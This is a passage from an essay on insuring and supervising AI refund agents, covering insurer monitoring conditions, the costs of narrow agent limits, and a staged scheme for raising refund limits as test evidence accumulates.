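Some insurers give advice about monitoring. According to the security company Adversa AI, the insurer QBE recommends usage caps, spending limits, real-time alerts and full logs in its guidance on the theft of access to companies' AI models. Adversa AI thinks insurers will turn lists like this into conditions of cover. It sells security testing, so it would profit if they did.

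The best-measured evidence that insurance can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) covers 14 years of leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan had paid for clean-ups from a public fund, which gave owners of risky tanks no reason to improve them. When the state stopped paying in the 1990s, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for risky tanks. Leaks in Michigan then fell by more than 20% relative to states that kept their public funds, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

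Insurers can price cover for a fuel tank well because they know its age, its material and how often similar tanks have leaked. They have few past claims over AI agents to work from, and they are no better than courts at judging how attentively staff read the conversations. They can check a refund limit in a minute, however, so insurance could favour narrow agents.

An insurer that cannot verify monitoring can lead a retailer to narrow its agent's job, as the invented figures for the wide and narrow refund agents show. Suppose the insurer pays for all the harm and charges exactly the harm it expects. If it can verify monitoring, it charges $12,000 a month for the wide, monitored agent. The retailer pays another $15,000 for the monitoring and keeps $43,000 of the agent's $70,000 value. If the insurer cannot verify monitoring, it charges $60,000 for the wide agent and $10,000 for the narrow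 one, whether or not the retailer monitors them. The retailer then keeps at most $10,000 with the wide agent and $30,000 with the narrow one, so it narrows the agent's job and stops monitoring. This loses $13,000 a month of value that verifiable monitoring would have preserved. Reliable logs that an outsider can audit would therefore be worth money to a careful retailer.

### What narrowness costs

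A narrow job limits how much can go wrong before anyone reacts. If a faulty agent makes 400 payments before somebody stops it, a limit of £20 per payment caps the loss at £8,000, and a limit of £100 caps it at £40,000. Narrow jobs are also easier to check, since a clerk can learn one refund policy thoroughly. The retailer also has to restrict the agent's access to data to protect customers' bank details.

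When an agent is given a narrow job, the people who lose are often outside the company. A customer with a valid £60 claim may wait three days for a clerk when the agent could have paid at once. Narrow limits can also reduce safety. Some passengers who cannot take a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead, and Potter cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries. But that average covers all of Waymo's driverless miles and is weak evidence about the risk to people working on a closed freeway lane, so the freeway ban may still have been right.

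Employees may also get round the limits. In a survey that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% of British employees said they had used consumer AI tools at work without approval. Microsoft sells AI tools for workplace use, and the survey does not establish that strict limits led employees to use unapproved ones. But a clerk with a long queue of £60 claims might paste customers' complaints into a chatbot on a personal account. The retailer would have no logs of this and no way to stop it, and would have been better off letting its own agent handle the claims under supervision.

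Large companies cope better with strict conditions, because an audit or a lawyer costs about the same whether the agent handles 500 claims a month or 500,000. At least one insurer, HSB, sells AI liability cover for small businesses, which it launched in March 2026, according to AgentInsured, a website about the market. But the policy covers injury, property damage and advertising injury, which a refund agent doesn't usually cause.

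### Widening the refund agent's job in stages

A retailer could start the agent on small refunds and raise the limit as evidence accumulates, much as airlines gained permission to fly twin-engine aircraft further from an airport. The thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from any law or standard.

| Agent may refund alone, up to | Highest acceptable error rate | Test cases, with at most two wrong | Time at fifty cases a week | Extra safeguard |
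|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 5% | 130 | 3 weeks | Staff read a random sample every week |
| £50 | 2% | 320 | 7 weeks | Alert when refunds per hour jump |
| £100 | 1% | 630 | 13 weeks | Payments stop automatically at five times the usual rate |
| £250 | 0.4% | 1,580 | 32 weeks | Somebody with power to stop the agent is always on duty |

The acceptable error rate falls as the limit rises, to keep the average loss at or below £1 per decision. For example, it is 5% for a £20 limit and 0.4% for a £250 limit, both of which give an average loss of £1. There are enough test cases that an agent with exactly the highest acceptable error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

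The test cases have to come from the next range of refunds, because an agent that handles £15 claims well may be fooled by a £200 one. Before the limit rises from £20 to £50, for example, the agent would recommend a decision on claims between those amounts while a clerk made the real one. The clerk should decide before seeing the recommendation, because a tired clerk may just agree with it and make the agent look better than it is.

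The test is strict enough that an agent with a 2% error rate, well within the 5% limit, would pass the first stage only about half the time. A retailer could be tempted to repeat the test until its agent passed by chance, and an agent with a 5% error rate would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The retailer should therefore record failed attempts and correct something before trying again.

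After some events, the retailer should return the agent to making recommendations, regardless of its error rate. For example, if the agent sends one customer's bank details to another, it should only make recommendations until somebody finds the cause.

The stages also favour large retailers. A shop that checked fifty cases a week would need 55 weeks to reach the £250 limit, while a chain that checked 500 a week could reach it in eight. If the developer replaced the model in the meantime, the shop could run its saved test cases through the new one in an afternoon and compare the results with the correct answers. It would still need some fresh cases, because customers and fraudsters change what they write.
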